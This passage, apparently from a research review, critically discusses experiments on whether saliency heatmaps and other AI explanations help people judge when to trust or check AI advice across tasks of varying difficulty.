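In the easier task, obesity screening, participants saw a computer-generated picture of a woman's body and decided whether its shape was normal or obese. In the harder task, they saw a face and decided whether the person was awake or drowsy. The researchers wanted realistic health problems that people without medical knowledge could attempt.

For each task, the team trained two neural networks and made heatmaps from both with Grad-CAM. They had found that their networks tended to pick up on marginal details of the images, which they expected to make the heatmaps hard to interpret, so they removed the backgrounds before training. For drowsiness, they also started from a network already trained on a large collection of faces.

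An uninterpretable heatmap in this study may therefore have accurately shown that the network had learned the wrong thing. If a heatmap highlights the wall behind a person's head, it is sensible to lose trust in the system.

In Experiment 1, the researchers checked that people found one set of heatmaps easier to interpret. They recruited 200 people through Yahoo! Japan and kept the 129 who passed an attention check. Each person saw 100 heatmaps from one of the four networks next to the original images, rated from 1 to 5 how well they could interpret how the AI had reached its judgement, and then answered the screening question themselves. The researchers selected the 50 highest-rated heatmaps from the networks meant to be interpretable and the 50 lowest-rated from the others.

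Choosing heatmaps from opposite ends in this way partly guarantees a difference in ratings, so the difference found on both tasks is unsurprising. But it was much larger for drowsiness (partial eta squared .25) than for obesity (.07). The harder task therefore also had the sharper contrast between good and bad heatmaps, so later results are hard to attribute to difficulty alone.

Participants were far more accurate on obesity than on drowsiness, confirming that drowsiness was the harder task. They were also more accurate than the AI on both tasks. Greater acceptance was therefore not in itself a good outcome in this study, because someone who accepted every answer would on average have done worse than someone who ignored the AI.

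### Accepting an answer and delegating the task

Experiment 2 had 209 new participants after the researchers excluded 41 for inattention or unusable trust ratings. Each participant saw 50 images, each for five seconds before having to respond.

Half of the conditions measured acceptance, which the paper calls compliance. The AI gave its answer, with or without a heatmap, and the participant accepted or rejected it. The other half measured delegation, which the paper calls reliance. Before seeing any answer, participants decided whether to leave the image to the AI or judge it themselves. The heatmap appeared only if they had chosen the AI, so it could affect their decisions about later images but not about the current one.

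Participants saw interpretable heatmaps, uninterpretable ones or none. Some also saw a sentence stating the AI's purpose, such as screening for obesity for use in healthcare counselling. With two tasks and two procedures, there were 24 combinations, with about nine people in each.

After every ten images, participants rated two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is the belief that the AI is capable, measured with eight words such as "reliable" and "skilled". Emotional trust is feeling secure, comfortable and content with it.

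### What the path models found

The researchers analysed the results with structural equation modelling, which estimates several regression equations at once. Users of this method draw a diagram with arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects, and software estimates a number for each arrow, called the path coefficient. A positive coefficient means that the effect tends to be higher when the cause is higher, holding the effect's other supposed causes constant. The diagram can include latent variables, which are not measured directly. Cognitive trust, for example, is what the eight ratings have in common.

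In the model, arrows ran from the purpose statement, the presence of a heatmap and its interpretability to cognitive and emotional trust, and from trust to acceptance or delegation. The first version did not fit the data for either task. The researchers then added an arrow from cognitive to emotional trust and included the AI's actual accuracy as an influence on both, after which all four models fitted well. Because they revised the model using the same data, the results are more exploratory than a test of hypotheses set in advance.

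The clearest results come from the conditions in which people accepted or rejected answers. The table gives the direction of each significant path.

| Influence | Obesity (easier) | Drowsiness (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap shown | None | Lower cognitive and emotional trust |
| Interpretability of the heatmap | None | Higher cognitive and emotional trust |
| Purpose stated | Higher cognitive trust | None |

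Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that people look for a justification when they cannot easily judge how reliable an AI is. On the easier task, participants could see whether an answer was right and had little reason to study the heatmap. On the harder task, they looked to the heatmap for reasons and lost trust if it made no sense.

The results for delegation are unclear because the paper contradicts itself. It reports that showing heatmaps reduced emotional trust on the easier task and that interpretability increased it, but its conclusions are written as if neither effect had appeared on that task.

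On the harder task, higher cognitive trust went with *less* acceptance and less delegation, which complicates any inference from trust to behaviour. Through its effect on trust, an interpretable heatmap would have made people accept fewer answers. The researchers had told participants that the AI would learn from their answers, and they suggest that people who thought it capable may have wanted to teach it. Participants also rated their trust after each block of ten decisions, but the researchers modelled those ratings as a cause of the decisions in that block. Rejecting several answers might instead have changed how people rated the AI.

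The sample is also small. Each person contributed up to five rows of data, one per block, so the 259 rows in the model for accepting answers on the harder task come from only about 52 people, or roughly 17 for each kind of heatmap display. Rows from the same person are not independent, and the paper mentions no correction for this, so its p-values are probably too small.

### Did any heatmap lower trust?

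The negative path for showing a heatmap does not mean that people who saw heatmaps trusted the AI less than people who saw none. The reason is in how the researchers coded the variables. Leaving out the other influences, the equation for trust is

$$\text{trust} = a + b_1 D + b_2 I$$

where $D$ is 1 if a heatmap appears and 0 if not, and $I$ is the average interpretability rating of the heatmaps shown, with 0 entered when there are none. A heatmap with a rating of $r$ therefore changes trust by $b_1 + b_2 r$. The coefficient $b_1$ on its own is the predicted effect of a heatmap with a rating of zero, but the scale started at 1, so no such heatmap existed.

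Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bad heatmaps have an average rating of 2 and the good ones an average of 4.

| Invented case | Effect of bad heatmaps | Effect of good heatmaps | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good heatmaps help | 0 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Bad heatmaps harm | −1 | 0 | −2 | +0.5 |

Both cases produce the reported negative path for display and positive path for interpretability. In one case none of the heatmaps lowers trust, and in the other none raises it. Average trust ratings for each of the three displays would show which case is closer to the truth, but the paper doesn't report them.

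On the harder task, people trusted the AI more when its heatmaps were easier to interpret. This is a reason to doubt the general claim that heatmaps help most when tasks are hard, since the effect depended on which heatmap people saw. *Dynamic Explanation Selection Towards Successful User-Decision Support with Explainable AI* (2024) cites the experiment as evidence that the effect of saliency maps on trust varies with both difficulty and interpretability. The role of difficulty is less certain than that of interpretability, because there were only two tasks, with different images and different networks, and the task with the stronger effect also had the larger gap in interpretability.

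The study also did not compare acceptance of right and wrong answers, so it cannot show whether interpretable heatmaps improved calibration. Participants might have trusted the AI more because the heatmap highlighted the eyes, as they would expect for drowsiness, whether or not the answer was right.

### How much explanation to show

Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada followed this up with two experiments on the amount of explanation, reported in *Experimental investigation of XAI design for visual task* (2024). The first used a classic visual search task, in which people look for a target among similar items. Displaying only the AI's result increased trust when the search was simple, while adding a highly interpretable heatmap increased trust when it was complex. The team ran the experiments because they worried that too much explanation could overload people and lead to inappropriate trust,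 according to *Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI* (2024), a second abstract that appears to describe the same work.

The second experiment measured performance on a more practical visual task, which improves on measuring trust alone. People did better on the simple version with the result alone than with multiple explanations. They did better on the complex version with the result and an interpretable heatmap than with multiple other explanations.

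That last comparison supports choosing a good heatmap over many explanations at once. It doesn't show whether the heatmap improved on advice alone for the complex task, because the comparison display also contained explanations. And if the AI was more accurate than the participants, the heatmap could have raised their scores just by persuading them to accept more of the AI's advice, as heatmap C did in the hundred cases.

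### Difficulty when there is no heatmap

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes two opposing ways that a task's difficulty can affect acceptance of AI advice, apart from any heatmap. People who find a task hard may rely more on the AI because they doubt themselves. But an AI also tends to make more errors on hard cases, and people who notice the errors may accept less of its advice.

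Their second experiment tested which of these effects was stronger. Fifty-six psychology students steered a simulated ship away from a collision while an aid called Caskade recommended turning left or right. A trial was hard when both turns would leave the ships about equally far apart, so the better one was difficult to pick. The researchers made Caskade err more often on those trials. Acceptance of its advice fell with difficulty, although they had predicted that it would rise.

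| Difficulty | Trials | Advice right | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 100% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 73% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 12 | 59% | 64.3% |

Acceptance fell by about 16 percentage points from easy to hard trials, while the accuracy of the advice fell by 41. The students adjusted in the right direction but not by enough. They rejected about a fifth of the recommendations on easy trials, although all of those recommendations were right. On hard trials, they accepted recommendations slightly more often than the recommendations were right.

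Part of the fall in acceptance comes from students recognising individual errors. Across all difficulties, they accepted 75.3% of right recommendations and 56.6% of wrong ones, a significant difference. If these rates had held at every difficulty level, the growing share of wrong advice would have lowered acceptance from 75.3% on easy trials to about 67.6% on hard ones, roughly half the observed fall. The rest suggests that students became warier of advice on hard trials in general, even when the aid was right.

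Pharmer and colleagues believe that the students learned from feedback that Caskade was less reliable on hard problems and trusted it less on those problems. After every trial, the students received a score for safety, efficiency and following the rules of navigation. But they rated their trust only once, at the end, so the study did not measure whether it varied with difficulty.

One set of figures also fits this account poorly. When Caskade was wrong, students who followed it ended up an average of 56 to 58 pixels from the other ship, while those who rejected it ended up only about 21 pixels away. Unless the labels in that table are reversed, the safety part of the score would have rewarded students for accepting bad advice. The researchers also suggest that people are overconfident about hard problems, an explanation that does not require them to notice the aid's errors.

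Showing students Caskade's stated confidence made no detectable difference to how often they accepted its advice. The half who saw it accepted 75.3% of recommendations, compared with 72.2% in the other group. Stated confidence differed less between hard and easy trials than accuracy did. It was 65–69% on hard trials and 75–80% on easy ones, while the advice was right 59% of the time on hard trials and always right on easy ones.

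### Soldiers judging distant targets

An experiment with soldiers appears to show the opposite effect of difficulty. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) had active-duty soldiers stand in a virtual street while a figure in uniform walked towards them from either 50 or 75 metres away. The soldiers had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was a friend or an enemy. The analysis covers 29 of the 36 soldiers who took part.

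In one condition, the figure had only a box around it. In the other two, an AI threat estimate also appeared above the box, as a bar or a row of ten dots that filled up as the estimated threat rose. The estimate fluctuated and became more accurate and more certain as the figure approached.

Distance made the task harder, with error rates of 40% for far starts and 30% for near ones. The AI's threat estimates had little or no effect on errors overall, but Gardony and colleagues infer from a bias in the answers that soldiers relied more on the AI when they could not see the target well. When camouflage patterns were clear, soldiers seemed to call someone an enemy only when fairly sure, so their "enemy" answers were wrong less often than their "friendly" ones. This caution persisted with every display for near starts, but for far starts it persisted with the box alone and disappeared when the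 AI estimate was visible.

This is indirect evidence, because the researchers did not measure how often soldiers' answers agreed with the AI's estimate. Even the bias with the box alone was not certain for far starts, where the 95% interval for the difference ran from −.36 to .01. Losing the bias was hardly an improvement, since 18% of "enemy" answers for far starts were wrong with the box and 33% with the row of dots, although the intervals around those figures overlap considerably. If the soldiers did rely more on the AI, they probably mistook more friendly soldiers for enemies as a result.

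A third experiment measured acceptance more directly. In *Guided By AI* (2024), Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley asked people to search a map of social media posts for individuals who might be affected by an epidemic, while an algorithm suggested where to look. Participants accepted more suggestions on the harder task, even though the suggestions were less accurate on that task. Making the system more transparent had no significant effect on how many suggestions they used or on their trust ratings.

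### Why the results might differ

People may differ in whether they notice that the AI gets worse as the task gets harder. The ship students watched each manoeuvre play out and then received a score for it. The soldiers would have found the AI's errors harder to pick out, because the points they saw combined the main task with a second one, watching windows for civilians, and they answered in 3.3 seconds on average.

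They may also differ in whether they notice the difficulty. A soldier can see that a figure is far away, but a student looking at two ships may not realise that a left and a right turn are almost equally safe, and so would have no reason to doubt their own judgement. The students could also rely on a rule that they should normally turn right and pass behind the other ship. They accepted 82% of recommendations to turn right and 70% of those to turn left.

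No one has tested these explanations against each other. In the ship experiment, the hard trials also had unreliable advice by design, and the soldiers' threat estimates were least accurate when the target was farthest away. A better test would vary how hard the task is for people while keeping the AI's accuracy constant, then vary the AI's accuracy while keeping the difficulty constant. Adding a heatmap to half of the trials would show whether it makes people more alert to errors or gives them a reason to stop looking.

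### A registered trial on complexity and explanations

*AI, Complexity, and Explanations* (Andor, 2026), a much larger experiment, may help with part of this. The registered trial is led by RWI, a German economic research institute, and has 9,000 planned respondents in the United States, Spain and Germany. Participants choose between lotteries, and then another participant or an AI system selects the lottery that will be played. They can keep that choice or overrule it, and the researchers measure how much compensation participants would want for doing so.

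Half of the participants see simple lotteries and half see compound ones, in which winning one draw only gives entry to another. For example, a 25% chance of €100 is the same as winning €100 if two coin tosses in a row go your way, but the second takes more thought. Within each half, the plan assigns 1,260 people each to a human decision-maker, an AI without an explanation, and an AI with an explanation given beforehand, and 420 to an AI with an explanation given afterwards.

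Data collection was due to run from 12 December 2025 to 15 January 2026. The registry entry, last updated on 9 January 2026, lists the trial as in development and contains no results.

The trial randomises complexity and explanations separately, which the ship and soldier experiments did not, but it has no images or heatmaps. It is also less suited to measuring calibration, because the lotteries differ in risk as well as expected value, and a cautious person can reasonably overrule an AI that picks the riskier one. To identify wrong advice, the researchers would need pairs in which one lottery is better for everyone, for instance because it pays more at the same odds.

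## Whether people can check advice on hard decisions

The ship students probably had a better chance than the soldiers of spotting the AI's mistakes. Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that an explanation helps people decide well only to the extent that it lets them check whether the advice is right. An explanation can be easy to understand, or describe the AI's reasoning accurately, without helping them do this. Fok adds that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation, which would account for the many experiments in which explanations brought no benefit.

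Explanations may be more useful on hard tasks, because people need the most help checking advice there, or less useful, because people may have nothing to check the advice against. Experiments have found both effects.

### What checking costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose a similar idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Someone who receives advice can accept it unchecked, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. They argue that people tend to choose whichever option seems most worthwhile, given the effort it takes and its chance of producing the right answer. On this account, overreliance is a choice that depends on circumstances, whereas earlier researchers had often treated it as a fixed bias.

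The researchers describe their model in words. A simple version in symbols makes its predictions easier to see. Let $V$ be the value of a right answer, $s$ the cost of solving the task alone, $c$ the cost of checking the advice, $p$ the chance that the advice is right, and $q$ the chance that a check exposes wrong advice. Assume that people who solve the task alone always get it right and that a check never makes them reject right advice. The three options are then worth

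$$\text{accept: } pV \qquad \text{solve alone: } V-s \qquad \text{check: } pV+(1-p)\,q\,(V-s)-c$$

The middle term for checking covers the cases in which the person catches an error and then has to solve the task after all. Checking is better than accepting when

$$c < (1-p)\,q\,(V-s)$$

Suppose a person has to find the way out of a maze with advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time. A right answer is worth 100, and checking the advice always exposes an error. These numbers and the ones below are invented. The AI can explain its advice by highlighting its path on the maze or by listing the turns in words, which takes longer to follow.

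| Maze | Cost of solving | Solve alone | Accept unchecked | Check a highlighted path | Check a written path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 95 | 80 | 97 (cost 2) | 94 (cost 5) |
| Large | 40 | 60 | 80 | 87 (cost 5) | 72 (cost 20) |

In the small maze, people do best by solving the maze or checking the path, so they rarely accept a wrong exit even without an explanation. In the large maze, accepting advice that comes without an explanation is better than solving the maze. The highlighted path makes checking the best option, but the written path takes too much work to check. If a right answer were worth 500, solving the large maze alone (460) would again be better than accepting the advice (400).

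The model also implies that people check less as AI systems improve. In the large maze, checking an AI that is right 99% of the time is worthwhile only if the check costs less than 0.6.

For heatmaps, the important quantity is $q$, the chance that looking at the explanation exposes an error. If $q$ is zero, even a quick check is wasted effort. For a saliency map on an ambiguous image, $q$ may be close to zero.

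### Biographies with more than one plausible answer

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested how the effect of explanations changes with task difficulty. In June 2023, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI's suggested answer appeared above the text. For 97 participants, LIME also highlighted the words that counted most for and against that answer. The other 103 saw only the suggestion. The highlights resembled those in the hotel-review experiment.

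The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If $a$ is the share of people who chose the most popular answer for a biography, its difficulty is

$$d = 1-\frac{a-0.2}{0.8}$$

With five professions to choose from, the most popular answer must have at least 20% of the votes. A biography on which everyone agrees scores 0, and one whose votes are split evenly among all five answers scores 1. The score does not depend on whether the most popular answer is right.

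The analysis covers 14 biographies for which the AI was wrong. The easiest described a woman who began her teaching career at an elementary school. About 96% of people labelling it without AI gave the same answer, but the AI suggested "professor". The hardest described the founder of a centre that uses movement to help children with learning difficulties. The official answer was "teacher" and the AI suggested "psychologist", while only about half of the people labelling it agreed on any one answer.

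Acceptance of wrong advice rose steeply with difficulty in both groups, but it started lower and rose faster in the group with highlighted words. The interaction was significant (p = .039). From the coefficients, the difference between the groups in the log-odds of accepting wrong advice is

$$\text{bare advice} - \text{highlights} = 1.10 - 2.22\,d$$

For the easiest biography ($d$ = 0.055), the odds of accepting the advice were about 2.7 times as high when people saw the advice alone as when they also saw highlights. The difference disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5. For the hardest biography (0.611), the odds were about 1.3 times as high with highlights as without them.

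Zhang and colleagues also fitted separate models for three levels of difficulty. The table below shows the percentage of people who chose the AI's wrong answer, calculated from the models' coefficients. The last column gives the results of tests for a difference between the two kinds of advice.

| Difficulty | Biographies | No AI | Bare advice | Advice with highlights | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
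| Easy (below 0.25) | 3 | 4% | 21% | 13% | .141 |
| Medium (0.25–0.5) | 8 | 26% | 48% | 43% | .210 |
| Hard (above 0.5) | 3 | 51% | 74% | 77% | .585 |

Wrong advice misled people even on easy biographies, which surprised the researchers. They had expected explanations to make no difference there, because people could easily answer by themselves. But wrong advice raised the share of wrong answers by 17 percentage points without highlights and by only 9 with them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can use an explanation to check the AI when they already know the answer. They suggest that explanations could help people who supervise many easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation.

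The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests. None of the three differences is significant on its own. The statistical model accounts for variation between participants but not between biographies, and with only 14 biographies, the interaction might differ with another set. The possible reversal depends on three of the 14 biographies.

On the hard biographies, half of the people who saw no AI advice chose the answer that counts as the AI's error, so much of the agreement with the AI there is not reliance on it. Some of the official answers are also debatable. One biography describes a woman with a doctorate in organisational behaviour who was a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years. The AI suggested "professor", but the official answer was "psychologist", so anyone who agreed with the AI counted as overreliant. The text did not settle which answer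 was right, so highlighting words in it could not have helped readers check the AI's suggestion.

Fok distinguishes between judging reliance on AI by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. For readers who cannot decide between two professions, accepting advice from an AI that is usually right is a good strategy, even though the outcome is sometimes bad.

The results also do not show whether the highlights helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Participants saw 14 other biographies with correct advice, but the researchers did not analyse how often people accepted it. The highlights may have helped people spot errors on easy biographies or made them more reluctant to accept any advice.

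### Noisy photographs and brain activity

In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (2024), Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues report a laboratory experiment that did record both kinds of error. The 34 participants each identified objects in 240 photographs obscured by varying amounts of visual noise. They had six seconds to choose one of four answers for each photograph. They then saw the photograph again with the AI's answer, and in half of the cases with a Grad-CAM heatmap as well, before giving a final answer. The AI was right 80% of the time.

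The researchers used EEG to measure how hard each photograph was for each person. They used the same kind of workload index as the air traffic experiment, but recorded it while people gave their first answer, before any advice appeared. The readings therefore could not depend on how closely people examined the advice. An algorithm then sorted each person's readings into low and high workload. The results matched the difficulty assigned beforehand for 79% of the easy and hard photographs.

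People were much more likely to give in to wrong advice when workload was high. The odds of correct self-reliance, which RSR measures, were about a tenth of those at low workload. People did not become significantly better at adopting right advice (p = .222), so they changed their answers more often without getting better at choosing when to change them. People with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone when workload was low, but less accurate than the AI alone when it was high.

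RSR falls partly because of how the researchers adapted it. With four possible answers, a person and the AI can give different wrong answers. If the person then switches to the AI's answer, the case counts as overreliance, but if the person keeps the first answer, the case is excluded. Such cases can only lower RSR, and they are more common on hard photographs, where first answers are more often wrong. This affects the comparison between advice with and without a heatmap much less.

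The heatmaps had no significant effect on RSR, RAIR, or the accuracy of final decisions at either level of workload. The paper reports the same statistics for the heatmaps' effect on RSR and on RAIR (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.74), so one set is probably a copying error. The sample was too small to rule out that heatmaps work differently on easy and hard photographs. For RSR, the interval for that interaction runs from 0.16 to 1.37.

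Zhang and colleagues think that saliency maps are unsuited to exposing errors, because the marked area often makes sense even when the answer is wrong. They show two photographs, one of an aircraft and one of a cat, in which the heatmap draws attention to an object that is easy to overlook. Such heatmaps could help someone accept correct advice, but these cases were probably too rare to change the averages. Also, people's main problem on hard photographs was failing to reject wrong advice, rather than failing to accept correct advice.

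### Mazes with a highlighted path

In five online experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found a clear benefit on a hard task. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits, only one of them reachable from the start. The mazes were 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 cells. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the recommended exit, and others also saw the AI's path to it highlighted.

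When the AI was wrong, its path always went through a wall, so participants could check the advice by following the path and looking for where it crossed a wall. They also practised with the AI beforehand and learned after each maze whether they had been right, so they could discover what an error looked like.

In the table of main estimates, a positive number means people accepted more wrong exits without the highlighted path. The numbers appear to be differences in log-odds, since a later comparison with a group that never accepted a wrong exit produced an estimate of about 40.

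| Comparison | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze: bare advice vs highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium maze: bare advice vs highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Large maze: bare advice vs highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Large maze, with bonuses: bare advice vs highlighted path | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |
| Medium maze: written vs highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
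| Large maze: written vs highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |

If these are log-odds, the odds of accepting a wrong exit in the large maze were about 5.7 times as high with advice alone as with the path. The fourth row comes from a separate experiment with 114 new participants, which repeated the finding.

In an exploratory analysis, the people who saw the path in the large maze were also more accurate overall. Four-fifths of the advice was right, so accuracy would have fallen if they had rejected much more of it. They must have rejected more wrong advice while still accepting most of the right advice, an improvement in calibration that neither of Zhang's experiments found.

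It is less certain that the benefit grows with difficulty. The model predicts this, but the researchers tested each maze size separately and did not report a test of whether the effects differ. The estimate for the medium maze lies just inside the interval for the large one. The interval for the small maze includes both a large benefit and a considerable harm. However, there was probably little overreliance to reduce on small mazes, because the researchers had kept only those that all six of their test solvers got right.

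The written path listed turns such as "left, left, up, right". It contained the same information but did not reduce overreliance compared with advice alone, as the model predicts when checking takes too much work. It did not increase overreliance either, so the mere presence of an explanation did not persuade people.

In another version, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw this accepted a wrong exit. The group had only 15 people, who each received three wrong recommendations, and zero errors in 45 decisions is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The color change is also closer to an alarm than to an explanation, and a real system that could detect its own illegal move would not need a person to catch it.

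As the model predicts, people accepted fewer wrong exits in the large maze when each right answer earned 50 cents instead of one, with or without a path. The last experiment measured how much people valued the path by offering them a choice between receiving 100 credits with advice alone and fewer credits with advice and a path. They gave up about 17 more credits for the path in the medium maze than in the small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. This shows that people want explanations that save effort, but they might pay just as readily for one that saved effort by reassuring them.

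### Why the mazes and the biographies differ

Zhang and colleagues point out that the mazes and the biographies were difficult in different ways. A large maze takes more effort than a small one, but anyone who spends enough time on it will find the only reachable exit. The hard biographies took about as much effort to read as the easy ones, but were hard because more than one answer was plausible, and reading longer would not have removed the doubt. Zhang and colleagues argue that many professional decisions are like this. Two medical images can take the same effort to look at, even though the diagnosis is much less clear for one of them.

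A highlighted path through a maze proves that the AI chose the right exit if the path crosses no walls. A reader can check this in seconds, without the long search needed to find the path. Highlighted words in a biography, however, show only which words influenced the AI's answer. If the AI highlights "research" and suggests "professor", the reader still has to answer the original question of whether this researcher is a professor or a psychologist.

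In the model's terms, the path made $c$ small and $q$ close to one. The highlighted words may have taken little effort to read, but their $q$ was probably close to zero on hard biographies. On easy ones, readers could supply the missing evidence themselves.

Ordinary heatmaps may or may not help people check advice. The air traffic zones and the anomaly maps used in factory inspection are closer to the maze path, while Grad-CAM maps are closer to the highlighted words. Vasconcelos and colleagues say their result may not apply to highlights that mark only the most influential parts of an image or a sentence. Their simulated explanations also made every error visible.

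Because the type of difficulty and the type of explanation changed together, these experiments cannot show which matters more. An experiment could separate them by giving people large mazes with an overlay that marks the regions that most influenced the AI but does not show its path. If overreliance stayed high, the explanation would be the cause.

### Dog breeds and everyday objects

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested saliency maps in a task where people saw a photograph with a label from an image classifier and decided whether the label was right. One experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them everyday objects. The other used photographs of 120 dog breeds, which most people find much harder to tell apart. The two experiments had 320 participants, with 30 to 35 for each kind of explanation.

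All participants saw a short definition of the suggested category, three typical photographs of it, and the classifier's confidence as a percentage. One group saw nothing more. Two groups also saw a saliency map, made either by Grad-CAM or by Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. A fourth group saw a heatmap that marked the most conspicuous object and did not depend on the classifier. The fifth saw the three photographs from the suggested category that were, according to the classifier, most similar to the one being classified.

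The researchers chose the photographs so that half of the labels were wrong. The table shows the percentage of right and wrong labels that people accepted. Acceptance of wrong labels is 100 minus the accuracy reported for them, and the gaps come from the unrounded figures.

| Shown with the label | Objects: right accepted | Objects: wrong accepted | Gap | Dogs: right accepted | Dogs: wrong accepted | Gap |
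|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 75.1 | 58.3 | 16.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1 | 40.6 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 60.5 | 17.3 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7 | 39.7 | 47.0 | 79.0 | 67.5 | 11.5 |
| Conspicuous object | 83.8 | 39.6 | 44.2 | 71.2 | 53.8 | 17.4 |
| Similar photographs | 89.3 | 36.7 | 52.6 | 79.6 | 67.0 | 12.6 |

People in every group accepted more than half of the wrong labels for dogs. Grad-CAM raised acceptance of right and wrong labels by two or three points each, so the gap between them barely changed. With roughly 300 decisions on wrong labels in each group, changes that small could be due to chance. Extremal Perturbation raised acceptance of wrong labels by nine points and of right labels by only four, so it made people more likely to accept labels but worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. In a comparison that also included photographs altered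 to fool the classifier, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the confidence score.

Nguyen and colleagues note that heatmaps often covered a large part of the dog's body without picking out a feature that distinguishes the breed. A person who doesn't know how two breeds differ cannot use such a map to check the label. The most dangerous errors were those the classifier made with at least 80% confidence. People accepted 74% of these wrong dog labels with the confidence score alone, 80% with Grad-CAM and 85% with Extremal Perturbation.

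With everyday objects, people who could compare the image with similar photographs accepted more right labels and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the confidence score, as with heatmap A in the hundred cases. In one example, the classifier had mistaken a bee-eater for a lorikeet, and the lorikeets shown next to it had blue and orange plumage that the bee-eater lacked. With dogs, the comparison misled people because the suggested breed often looked almost identical to the real one. Acceptance of wrong labels rose to 67%, about as high as with Extremal Perturbation.

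A small follow-up tested 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision on the same kind of photographs as the first experiment. The six who saw similar photographs for comparison were right in 77% of cases, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right in 68%. Knowing how the maps work did not make up for the information they leave out, although groups this small show little more than a tendency.

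### People and AI against the AI alone

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be on the original collections, where most labels are right. They compared people with the classifier alone, which accepted a label whenever its confidence reached a threshold. With everyday objects, the classifier was right 80.8% of the time, people who saw only its confidence 84.8%, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%. With dogs, the classifier was right 81.1% of the time. People did worse than that with the confidence score alone and with every kind of heatmap, with accuracy as low as 76.5%.

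People fell short even without heatmaps, so the heatmaps did not cause the whole shortfall. On dog breeds, involving untrained people made decisions worse, and adding heatmaps didn't fix this. Accepting practically every label would have been right about 77% of the time. This comparison slightly favours the classifier, since the researchers chose its threshold on the same collection they used to score it.

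Only the group shown similar photographs beat the classifier on dogs, with 82.9% accuracy. The acceptance rates suggest that this group gained accuracy by agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right, as people did with heatmap C, rather than by checking its advice. The classifier labels about 71% of the dog photographs in the original collection correctly and with high confidence. People shown similar photographs accepted 97% of these labels, compared with 87% for people shown only the confidence score.

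The classifier in these experiments is now old, and it labelled only 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Current systems make fewer errors, and the remaining errors are probably harder for an untrained person to spot. More recent work has not overturned the main result, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) supports the same conclusion for explanations in words.

### Whether people read the explanation

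A check can expose an error only if people carry it out. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to use a table of grades and other data to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The 283 people in the analysis gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw how each piece of data influenced it, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

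In a second round of data collection, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. Participants still improved, from 65.5% correct on their first answers to 72.3% on their final ones. The AI was right about 73% of the time, so people with its help did no better on average than the AI alone.

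The hidden instruction makes people look more careless than they were. It appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with the first answer of everyone who saw the case, so they had little reason to read on. The cost-benefit model predicts this behavior. Spillner and colleagues themselves concluded that the test was a poor measure of whether people took the task seriously. Quick decisions were also no less accurate. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people took longer over harder cases.

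People took about 1.9 times as long to make their final decision with highlights as with bare advice, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text, although all three explanations contained the same information. This supports the assumption, used in the maze experiments to compare written and highlighted paths, that some explanations take more effort to use than others.

People took a little over half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. Disagreement seems to prompt people to look more closely. On hard decisions, a person is more likely to have made the same mistake as the AI. Half of the people did so on the hardest biographies before they saw any advice. They then see no disagreement that could alert them to the mistake, and a plausible heatmap gives them another reason to move on.

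## Inspection tasks in which heatmaps improved decisions

Most of the experiments so far provide little evidence that heatmaps expose wrong advice. The results are better for visual inspection, in which people search an image for a small fault. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments, one with factory workers who checked circuit boards and one with radiologists who checked chest X-rays. In both, people who saw an AI system's score and a heatmap made better decisions than people who saw only the score. The heatmaps helped the factory workers tell right advice from wrong, but mostly made the radiologists more willing to agree with the AI.

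### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

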